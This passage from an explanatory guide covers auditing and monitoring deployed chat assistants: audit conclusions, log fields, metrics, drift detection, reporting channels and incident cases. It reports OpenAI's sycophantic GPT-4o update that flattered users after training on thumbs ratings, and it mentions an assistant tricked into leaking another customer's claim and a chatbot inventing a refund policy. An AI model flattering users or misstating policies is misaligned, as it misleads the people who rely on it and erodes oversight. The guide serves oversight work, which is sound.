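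Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties on their own. The Commission also adopted this text in October 2023, almost three years before it designated a chatbot, and the recital does not settle whether ChatGPT's answers without search fall under the audit. Its order of work also has a drawback, because controls can look robust and still miss the failures that matter, as happened with the 827 checks in Wu's personal assistant. An auditor of a chat system would be wise to send some test messages even when the controls look strong.

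When the auditor relies on a sample, she chooses its size and the sampling method without interference from the provider. Article 12 requires a representative sample that reflects the whole audited period and, as appropriate, personalisation, changes to the service, and groups such as minors or minorities. If the insurer switched models in July, a sample drawn only in May would not be representative. The auditor might also sample separately from night-time conversations and from customers who write poor English, since an average over all customers can hide a high failure rate among a few.

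The regulation sets no minimum sample size, but the auditor has to justify her choice in the audit report. Under Recital 33, she can do this by identifying the margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable. A representative sample works well for estimating common failures but is inefficient for finding rare ones. The insurer's auditor could read 5,000 random conversations and also search all 1,000,000 for emergencies, as long as she keeps the two sets of results separate.

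### The possible conclusions

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion for each obligation. Article 8 allows three possible conclusions and also covers cases where the auditor cannot reach one. The examples assume that the insurer has a duty to keep its assistant from delaying emergency care.

| Result | When the auditor reaches it | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The provider complied | Emergency questions lead to the right advice, and the controls work |
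| Positive with comments | The provider complied, but the auditor remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not change the result | The advice is right, but the insurer should review its filter monthly |
| Negative | The provider did not comply | The assistant told customers with chest pain to wait |
| No conclusion | The auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance and explains why | The insurer lost the night-time logs |

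An auditor needs as much assurance for a negative conclusion as for a positive one, so missing logs neither prove bad advice nor justify a positive conclusion. If the provider broke a rule for only part of the period, say for three weeks in July, the auditor has to document that.

Under Recital 16, if a provider meets its own benchmarks but the auditor finds fault with them, the audit conclusion is "positive with comments". A provider with a poor benchmark could therefore receive a positive result, so the auditor's comments on the benchmarks deserve attention.

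The auditor uses the separate conclusions to form an overall opinion on whether the provider met its legal obligations. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The effect of a missing conclusion is less clear. Read literally, the rules allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments" even if the auditor could not judge one of the obligations, so a careful reader will check each conclusion.

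### What the first audits did

The first audits under these rules covered older kinds of service. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked three provisions that depend on algorithms.

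| Question for the auditor | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users control what the platform recommends? | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Does the platform avoid ads based on profiling for minors? | Reported validating how the platform sorts minors from adults, without giving a method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined, because the Commission was already investigating |
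| Does it avoid ads targeted by sensitive data, such as health? | Found that advertisers could not select such data | Pointed to a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested that the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

Several of these checks rely on what users tell the platform or what the platform tells the auditor. A 12-year-old who claims to be 19 passes a check of stated age. Platforms' explanations of their own systems can be wrong too. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok displayed the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented.

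TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not verify something. The other platforms received positive ones, although their auditors faced comparable technical difficulties. If this pattern held generally, it would reward auditors for looking less closely. The pattern also fits poorly with Article 8, which says an auditor who merely lacks evidence should explain why she cannot reach a conclusion.

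However, the evidence for a general pattern is thin. All the admissions come from KPMG's work on TikTok, so the cause could be the firm's habits, the platform's conduct or the difficulty of the questions. The researchers had only the public versions of the audit reports, without the confidential annexes that hold technical details. They did not interview any auditors and could not verify that the auditors did what they described. They also acknowledge that their background may lead them to stress technical shortcomings. There is stronger evidence that auditors used very different methods for the same legal question, because the published reports describe those methods.

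These audits were first attempts. The law requires audits every year, so two more rounds should have followed by now, and auditors may have improved their methods. The study covers neither of those later rounds, so it may not reflect current practice.

The researchers propose to supplement such audits with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts simulate 14- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests. The accounts use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor compares how many personalised ads each group sees. This measures behaviour over time without relying on what the platform reports about itself. But the proposed rule for interpreting the result is faulty, because it would treat the platform as profiling minors unless they saw significantly fewer personalised ads than the adults. If the test used too few accounts, a platform that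 does nothing wrong could fail it. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users are often unrealistic and that audits using them have been hard to replicate.

Simulated customers are easier to use with a chat assistant, because they only have to write messages. The insurer's auditor could have a program ask about chest pain in 200 different ways every week and record when the advice changes. ChatGPT's first auditor will face a similar choice when checking the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off memory between sessions might satisfy this duty, but notes that ChatGPT would still tailor its answers to what the user reveals within a session. An auditor who only confirms that the switch exists would repeat EY's check at Facebook. To find out what the switch does, the auditor would have to compare answers with memory on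 and off.

### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to a model's developer, so an insurer that runs a chatbot on another company's model would not have to commission an audit.

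SB 315 resembles laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. An auditor under such a law would naturally check whether the developer follows its framework, mainly using test results, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. She could confirm that the developer ran every promised test for help with biological weapons and still learn nothing about what the model tells people with chest pain.

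A right to all necessary data, like the one in the DSA rules, would not close this gap, because customers' conversations may not count as necessary for auditing a framework. The developer may not even have the relevant conversations, because much of what happens in them takes place in the insurer's own software and is recorded only if the insurer chose to store it.

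## What logs and metrics record and what they miss

If the insurer did store the chest-pain conversation, a full log entry might contain the fields below. Other choices are possible because practitioners have no common standard. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

| Field | Entry for the chest-pain conversation | What the auditor cannot answer without it |
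|---|---|---|
| Time | July 14, 23:42:08 to 23:44:51, with a time for each message | Was anyone staffing the queue? Which policy terms applied? |
| Model and instruction version | Exact release of the model, version 41 of the system prompt, all settings | Did the failure begin with a change to the system? |
| Messages | Full text of the question about chest pain and of the advice to wait | Was there a failure at all, and how severe was it? |
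| Retrieved documents | The page on claims, in its March version; no page on emergencies | Did the search miss the right page, or did the model ignore it? |
| Tool calls | Claim status look-up, result "decision pending" | Did the model invent the pending decision? |
| Filter scores | Self-harm 0.02, violence 0.01, alarm threshold 0.50 | Did the filter miss the danger, or did other software ignore its warning? |
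| Handover | None requested, none offered | Did the customer ask for a person, and did anyone answer? |
| Feedback | None | Did the customer approve or object? |

The search function, the claims tool and the staff queue often keep separate records, so every record needs the same conversation number. The log also needs a copy of the text the model received. If it holds only a link to the page on claims and the insurer has since corrected that page, the auditor will read the corrected text instead of what the model was given. The log should also keep the messages as the model received them, because software may silently cut a long conversation to fit the model's input. The customer's remark about his arm could then be visible in the chat window but missing from the input. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recommends a warning when the input is more than 85% full.

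A model's name does not reliably identify its version. In March 2023, developers who used GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface noticed changes in its behaviour, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to Bajaj, reports on a developer forum revealed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert had fired. The insurer should therefore store any version details that the developer's software returns with each reply.

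Even from a complete entry, the auditor may not learn whether the man was 25 or 80.

### Four families of metric

*High-quality Conversational Systems* (Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues, 2022) recommended several metrics for the customer service chatbots of the time, which sorted each question into a fixed topic and followed a mostly scripted dialogue. These metrics included the staff time saved, the share of "contained" conversations, which the chatbot completed without staff, and the number of conversations it handled outside business hours. The chest-pain conversation would improve all three. The paper also recommended counting how often customers get the right answer or a timely referral to a person. That is a better measure, but someone has to judge the conversations first.

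Most metrics for a chat assistant belong to one of four families.

| Family | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Uptime | minutes in which the assistant worked / all minutes in the period |
| | Delay | time of the reply − time of the customer's message |
| | Error rate | requests that ended in a technical error / all requests |
| Interaction | Handover rate | conversations that reached staff / all conversations |
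| | Repeat contact rate | conversations after which the customer returned with the same problem within seven days / all conversations |
| | Abandonment rate | conversations that the customer left before getting an answer / all conversations |
| Quality | Resolution rate | conversations that solved the customer's problem / conversations checked |
| | Correctness rate | replies that reviewers rated correct / replies they rated |
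| Safety | Flag rate | conversations that an automatic check marked as possible failures / all conversations |
| | Refusal rate | conversations in which the assistant declined to answer / all conversations |

Operational metrics show technical failures fastest. If the claims tool times out on Monday mornings, the error rate rises within minutes. But when the assistant told the man with chest pain to wait, it replied in two seconds and without a technical error, so these metrics show no problem with his conversation.

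A rise in repeat contacts can be a sign that customers do not understand new policy terms. But interaction metrics are hard to interpret. A low handover rate may mean that the assistant solves most problems or that it makes staff hard to reach. Some critical failures do not affect these metrics at all. For example, a stranger who persuades the assistant to reveal another customer's claim has what he wanted, so he has no reason to ask for staff, contact the company again or abandon the conversation.

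Quality metrics depend on ratings of each checked conversation by a person or a language model (a "model judge"). Reviewers would notice that the assistant quotes an old excess. But reviewers instructed only to compare replies with the policy terms may rate the advice to wait as correct, because it describes the claims procedure accurately. Reference answers are also scarce. Rao and colleagues cite research in which the correct labels for live conversations often arrived late, were expensive or did not exist.

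An auditor can use safety metrics to spot a wave of attempts to trick the assistant, or a new filter that blocks harmless questions about medicines. But a filter without a category for medical emergencies will pass a message that mentions a "tight chest", so neither the flag rate nor the refusal rate changes. Automatic flags can also be wrong, so a rising flag rate does not prove that failures have increased.

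Rare failures barely change an average, even when reviewers recognise them. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations out of a million in a month and rate the replies in 94% of them as correct. Chance can move this result by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If critical failures double from 100 to 200 a month, the true percentage falls by only 0.01 points.

Critical failures can still go unnoticed when failures are weighted by severity. Bajaj proposes a "failure budget" in which a critical failure counts three times as much as a medium one, and a customer-facing chatbot may have five weighted failures per 1,000 requests. If each conversation counts as one request, the insurer's 100 critical failures add up to 0.3 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, or 6% of the budget. Bajaj labels anything below 50% "healthy". Under the strictest budget, intended for uses such as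 medical triage, the insurer would reach 30% and still be healthy. Bajaj's worked example makes the method look more sensitive than it is, because it gives a credit tool's budget use as 50% where the formula yields 5%. Auditors need to count critical failures separately and can use a budget of this kind for non-critical ones.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires government agencies to monitor measures from all these families and to test systems periodically after deployment. The testing gives agencies some chance of finding failures that their metrics cannot detect.

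### Drift detection

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in what customers ask or how the system responds. To detect it, the insurer sets a baseline from a period it has checked, then looks for deviations too large to be due to chance.

Suppose that 200 customers a day ask about emergencies, and the assistant normally hands 60% of them, or 120, to staff. If the conversations are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the daily number is

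√(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 6.9

A common rule raises an alert when a value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which here means below about 99 or above about 141. The day after a change to the instructions, staff receive only 90 of these customers, so the program raises an alert.

Monitoring only the total number of handovers would have missed this. The insurer has about 33,000 conversations a day, and if staff normally receive 10% of them, the total can vary by roughly 160 in either direction without an alert. The 30 missing handovers are well within that range. Splitting the data by topic makes the change visible but also produces more false alarms. With this rule, a stable metric gives a false alarm about once in 370 days, so 50 independent metrics would produce about one a week. The insurer should also compare Mondays with Mondays, because customers' questions follow weekly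 and seasonal patterns.

An alert does not identify its cause. Ackerman and colleagues describe a Covid-19 chatbot whose users first asked about quarantine and later about vaccines. In such a case, the users' questions have changed, but the chatbot may be working as before. The insurer can distinguish this from a change in the system by sending the same 100 test questions every day. If the answers change, the cause is in the system.

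Drift detection has a serious gap because it finds only change. If the assistant has, since its launch, told people with chest pain to wait, the failure is part of the baseline and will never raise an alert. Drift detection can also miss a change if it tracks the wrong metric. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

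### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company had trained the model using a set of reward signals, which score its replies so that training can make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

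In the trial before release, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on these measures. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the same problem in general terms when they cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target.

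OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. The company spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company acted quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people a week.

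OpenAI's safety tests did not cover what the metrics missed. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on topics such as suicide and health. It used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI later promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics look good.

OpenAI's account of the order of events is credible because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain, since the company called it an early assessment and gave no figures for how often the model flattered users before and after the update.

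The insurer could make the same mistake on a small scale. A customer who hears that his claim will certainly be paid is likely to press thumbs-up, even if the assistant is wrong. An auditor who sees satisfaction rise after an update should ask for the correctness rate over the same weeks and any notes of testers' doubts.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. At first, Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. When the complaints persisted, it opened an investigation in late August and found three overlapping bugs.

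- A routing error, from August 5, sent some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs.
- A wrong server setting, from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that did not belong. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious errors.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, sometimes led the system to drop the most probable next piece of text. Anthropic exposed it in late August by removing an earlier workaround that had hidden it. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

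Anthropic deployed fixes or withdrew the changes between September 2 and 12, and the corrected routing reached the last outside platform on September 18. The company's evaluations had not captured the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine traffic change made the routing error worse, but the company did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. Its privacy rules protected users but also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

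An auditor has to check whether a rate counts requests or users. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests for most of August, yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, because people send many messages and the share of misrouted requests later rose. The harm was also uneven, because a user whose message had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. If the log records which server handled each request, an auditor can compare quality by server, which makes such a fault easier to see than in the overall average.

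In the spring of 2026, users again complained about problems before evaluations detected them. Anthropic traced the complaints to the length limit, the bug that erased the model's reasoning, and a deliberate change to Claude Code. On March 4, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program appear frozen. Internal tests showed slightly weaker results and much shorter delays for most tasks, so an auditor who looked only at delay would have recorded an improvement. Users soon reported that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

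The reasoning bug took more than a week to find and confirm, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The bug probably also affected other metrics, because erasing the reasoning stopped the system from reusing stored work from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of how often the system reused stored work might have helped engineers find the bug sooner.

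Outsiders also found evidence in logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo could measure the assistant's behaviour from the order of its tool calls, without anyone having to judge each answer.

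### Missing evidence

In all these cases the companies still had records to study, but an auditor cannot count on that. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue investigates incidents in which employees used AI tools without permission. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Wityak describes companies that took three days to discover that they could not find their logs or had never stored them. Others wrongly believed they were recording certain events. The insurer runs its assistant officially and is probably better organised, but the auditor can check this before agreeing on the scope by asking for the complete logs of ten conversations from dates she chooses.

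Short retention is the simplest cause of missing evidence. If the insurer deletes logs after 30 days and the man with chest pain complains after six weeks, nobody can look up what the assistant told him. An auditor who starts in December also cannot tell whether the failures began with a new model in July.

Other evidence is scattered, because the model's developer, the search function, the claims tool and the handover software may each hold part of one conversation. Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation among the main barriers to monitoring. Small inconsistencies between these records can also mislead an auditor. If the claims tool's clock runs three minutes fast, the status look-up seems to come after the reply, and she may wrongly conclude that the model invented the pending decision.

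Some conversations leave no log at all. To save money, the insurer may store only a random 10% of conversations, so the logs would include about 10 of the month's 100 critical failures. Because the sample is random, the auditor can allow for this in her estimate. Losses that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a crash deletes the logs of 20,000 night-time conversations, they would contain two critical failures at the average rate, but there could be many more because nobody staffs the queue at night. Customers may also have asked the insurer to delete their data, and someone may have altered logs on purpose, which requires separate checks.

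People who never use the assistant do not appear in its logs. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to look for such gaps, for instance by checking whether certain groups are missing from the assistant's users. If very few customers over 75 open the chat window, a low failure rate is weak evidence of how well the assistant would serve them.

The measuring equipment can fail without warning. If the insurer's filter service stops responding in June and the software records a score of 0 for each unchecked conversation, the flag rate falls and June looks unusually safe. The insurer can guard against this by recording "no score" instead of 0. It can also send the assistant a test message about chest pain every night, exclude it from the count of customer conversations, and raise an alarm if the filter does not flag it.

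Bajaj calls such faults "evaluation blindness", where a system fails while every measurement in place looks normal. For example, an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. The airline had no such policy, but no part of the system checked the chatbot's statements against the actual rules. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

In 19 of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, the failure was silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All five failures of evaluation systems were silent, as were 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures, but none of the four infrastructure failures were. This contrast is plausible, because standard monitoring is built to detect crashes and delays. The overall share of 53% is not a rate for chat assistants in general, because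 Bajaj's sources (court documents, regulatory filings, company accounts and press coverage) favour serious cases, and the collection includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not conversational AI. Bajaj also labelled the incidents alone, and a second expert checked only the class assigned to 20 of them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The law does not specify which fields a chat assistant would need to log for these purposes. A company could argue that times and error codes are enough,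 but an auditor could hardly identify a risk to health from them.

Under the Act, both providers and deployers have to keep the logs. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses a system in its work. The insurer would be a provider if it built the assistant itself and a deployer if it bought a finished product.

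Under Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs as part of the records those rules require. This would probably apply to an insurer.

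However, the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. The list of high-risk systems, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers those intended for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An assistant that explains cover and looks up claims does neither. The list also covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, but the insurer did not intend the assistant for that purpose, even though the man with chest pain used it in a similar way. If the insurer later let the assistant set prices for health policies, the logging duties would apply.

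None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance or deciding on public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
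| Systems that are covered because of EU product safety law, such as safety components of certain products | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems, already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The rule for older systems could matter a great deal for chat assistants, whose models and instructions change often. The amended article does not specify whether replacing only an assistant's model counts as a significant change in design.

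Even where the six-month minimum applies, it is short for a yearly audit. If the insurer keeps logs for exactly six months and the auditor starts work in January, she will find no logs from the first half of the previous year. She and the insurer would have to agree on a longer period before the audited year begins and justify it under data protection law.

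## What reports from users, staff and outsiders add

The log does not show whether the man with chest pain waited at home, but his daughter might mention it in a complaint. People also notice failures that automatic checks miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. The share reported by people is probably higher for bad advice, which triggers no technical error.

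### Six reporting channels

Apart from the reports that the law obliges companies to send to authorities, an auditor can draw on six channels.

| Channel | Who reports | What the record contains | Failures that rarely or never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Customers during the chat | Thumbs up or down, the rated reply, sometimes a comment | A wrong answer that the customer believed |
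| Complaints | Customers, relatives, an ombudsman | An account in the person's own words, often weeks later | A leak of personal data that the victim knows nothing about |
| Support tickets | Customers who need help, through the staff who write the ticket | The problem and its solution, under a fixed category | A failure that staff file under "claim delayed" |
| Staff reports | Claims handlers, engineers | A description, often with a suspected cause | Conversations that staff never see; mistakes they fear to admit |
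| Researchers' disclosures | Security specialists, academics | Steps for reproducing the failure | Failures that depend on a real customer's account |
| Public incident databases | Journalists, volunteers, members of the public | A summary with links to published sources | Anything that nobody published |

Few people use feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated a reply in about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. If the insurer's customers did the same, about two of the month's 100 critical failures would have a rating. Even those two ratings could be positive. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that users may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

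Users who rate conversations also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and in late 2024 about three quarters of these had a thumbs-up. It cautions against comparing rates in this self-selected group with rates in general traffic. However, Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so they can help auditors after the ordinary logs have been deleted.

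Customers give more feedback in their next message, such as "no, I asked about emergencies", than through rating buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all turns, while 0.6% had a button rating. The model's labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of a checked sample.

Users' critical remarks can reveal faults that a model judge overlooks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected such remarks from real conversations. A language model classed 47.9% of them as relevant to anyone with the same question. Many of the others were personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. The researchers had models revise each criticised reply twice, once with the user's remark and once without it. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when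 given the remark and 70% without it. When only the revision made with the remark fixed the problem, a model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

These figures are rough because the automatic check for whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers. The check was much more reliable for errors the researchers had planted, and in those cases the judge chose the corrected reply 54.6% of the time. A model judge's favorable rating of a reply is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to dismiss a customer's objection to it.

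Outsiders' reports usually lack the evidence needed to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases rely mostly on published information. Investigators also need activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools. If a newspaper writes about the chest-pain advice, a database may record the story, but only the insurer can check which page the search function retrieved.

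### The Veterans Affairs review

A large reporting system can still contain nothing about AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives its healthcare staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to use both with patient information. The department's Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, reviewed the tools' clinical use from October 2025 to February 2026. The inspectors reported in an interim memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

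VA OIG's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), covers 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical: 56 for clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Because staff chose which prompts to share, the 59% figure can't be applied to all use, and the department had no means of measuring how much of all use was clinical.

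Federal rules require agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health. The department had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to medical visits and drafts notes, as high-impact. It had not classified the chat tools this way, although most of the shared clinical prompts served a similar purpose. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rightly rejected the comparison, because a search engine finds links, while these tools write new text that staff can copy into a patient's record.

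The inspectors also searched the department's patient safety reports, about 180,000 a year, for any mention of AI and found none. That is very weak evidence of how often the tools failed, because the reporting form had no category for AI and a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient. No one could tell afterwards which medical records staff had written with AI, either. In a study of AI clinical documentation that VA OIG cites, 1.5% of the output was invented, and the researchers considered 44% of those inventions major. If the department's tools performed similarly, some errors probably reached patients' records without anyone reporting them as AI errors.

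The department's Under Secretary for Health agreed in principle to define permitted clinical uses and oversight responsibilities. He fully accepted two other recommendations, to consider extending the high-impact safeguards to the chat tools and to include AI risks in patient safety programmes. The target date for all three is April 2027. The department's patient safety centre also plans to add an AI category to the reporting form and to teach staff to recognise cases involving AI. The category will help only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. In its action plan, the department promises unspecified "transparency mechanisms", which may or may not include marking records written with AI.

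The insurer can easily avoid this problem by setting the ticket software to add the conversation number automatically when a customer contacts staff within seven days of a chat, whatever category the staff member chooses.

### From a report to evidence

Suppose the man's daughter emails the insurer on August 3. She writes that one evening in mid-July her father had chest pain, the chatbot told him to wait, and he stayed at home until morning. The auditor deals with her complaint in five steps.

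1. Match the report to its log. The insurer has three conversations under the father's policy number from mid-July, and only one mentions chest pain. The auditor has it exempted from routine deletion, which would otherwise remove it after 30 days, on August 13.
2. Remove duplicates. The father had already phoned the helpline on July 20, and on August 10 an ombudsman forwards a letter from the daughter. The insurer now has three reports of one failure. The auditor links them to the same conversation number but keeps each text, because the father told the helpline that he had waited only two hours.
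3. Reconstruct the conversation. She assembles everything the model received, including version 41 of the system prompt and the page on claims, and sends it to the same model version 50 times. The assistant advises waiting in 30 of the 50 replies. After she adds the missing page on emergencies, it does so in 2. The search function is therefore probably the main cause.
4. Search for similar cases. She searches July's logs for "chest", "tight" and "can't breathe", reads the 600 conversations she finds, and identifies nine more customers who received the same advice. Someone who wrote "my heart feels funny" would not be among them, so the total of ten is a minimum.
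5. Record what remains unverified. The log confirms the advice and the time. How long the man waited depends on two accounts that disagree, and no medical record shows whether the delay harmed him. The auditor also has no proof of what his screen displayed.

If she had found no matching log, the complaint could still have been true, since the insurer might have lost the record of the conversation or the man might have used his wife's account. She would have kept the report and marked it as unmatched.

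Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents in confidence and receive limited immunity from penalties. Similar protections might encourage the insurer's claims handlers to report problems. Two ASRS analysts screen each report within five working days, merge reports of the same event and sometimes phone the reporter, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They later remove all identifying details and destroy the originals. This protects reporters, but it would prevent an auditor from matching a report to a log, so the insurer should match reports to logs before anonymising them.

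NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. Even experts' memories can be unreliable. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. The auditor should likewise trust the log over the daughter's memory for the assistant's exact words, but has to rely on the family for what happened at home.

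### Why report counts are not failure rates

After removing duplicates and false reports, the number of reported failures depends on three quantities:

reported failures = conversations × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

The auditor sees only the result and, if the logs are complete, the number of conversations. In the invented figures below, she would draw the wrong conclusion from the reports in three of the four situations.

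| Situation | Conversations | Critical failures | Share reported | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 1,000,000 | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| A newspaper writes about the assistant | 1,000,000 | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| The insurer doubles its traffic | 2,000,000 | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| A new model fails twice as often, and the complaint form is harder to find | 1,000,000 | 200 | 2% | 4 |

An auditor can correct the number of reports for traffic by dividing it by the number of conversations. Correcting for publicity or a hard-to-find reporting form is harder because she doesn't know what share of failures people report.

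Aviation reports have the same limits. In a note on its statistics for 1994, NASA warned that the reports were voluntary and were not a valid statistical sample. It therefore could not specify how they related to all incidents, or whether that relationship had stayed the same over time. About 96% of reports came from pilots and 3% from controllers, so the database held far more pilot errors than controller errors. The FAA advises against using the data to estimate distributions or trends but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

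Traffic can also change the count. The system received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall is not evidence that flying became safer. Duplicates inflate the count. In 1993, NASA received 30,303 reports about 24,348 separate incidents. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, so counting only its entries misses most of them.

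NASA's one firm conclusion from the numbers is that at least 34,404 altitude overshoots occurred from 1988 to 1994, because people reported that many. Such a minimum is often enough to show that a problem needs attention. Unverified reports don't quite establish a minimum, but the insurer's ten confirmed conversations do. The auditor needs a separate calculation to estimate how many cases both the reports and a log review missed.

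*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies NASA's warning to AI. The registry covers AI agents (systems that act through tools or with delegated authority) and a few other autonomous machines. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, and merged duplicates to reach 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 184 records, or 38%, a real party suffered a consequence. The others showed only that harm was possible, for example when a researcher extracted data from a test account.

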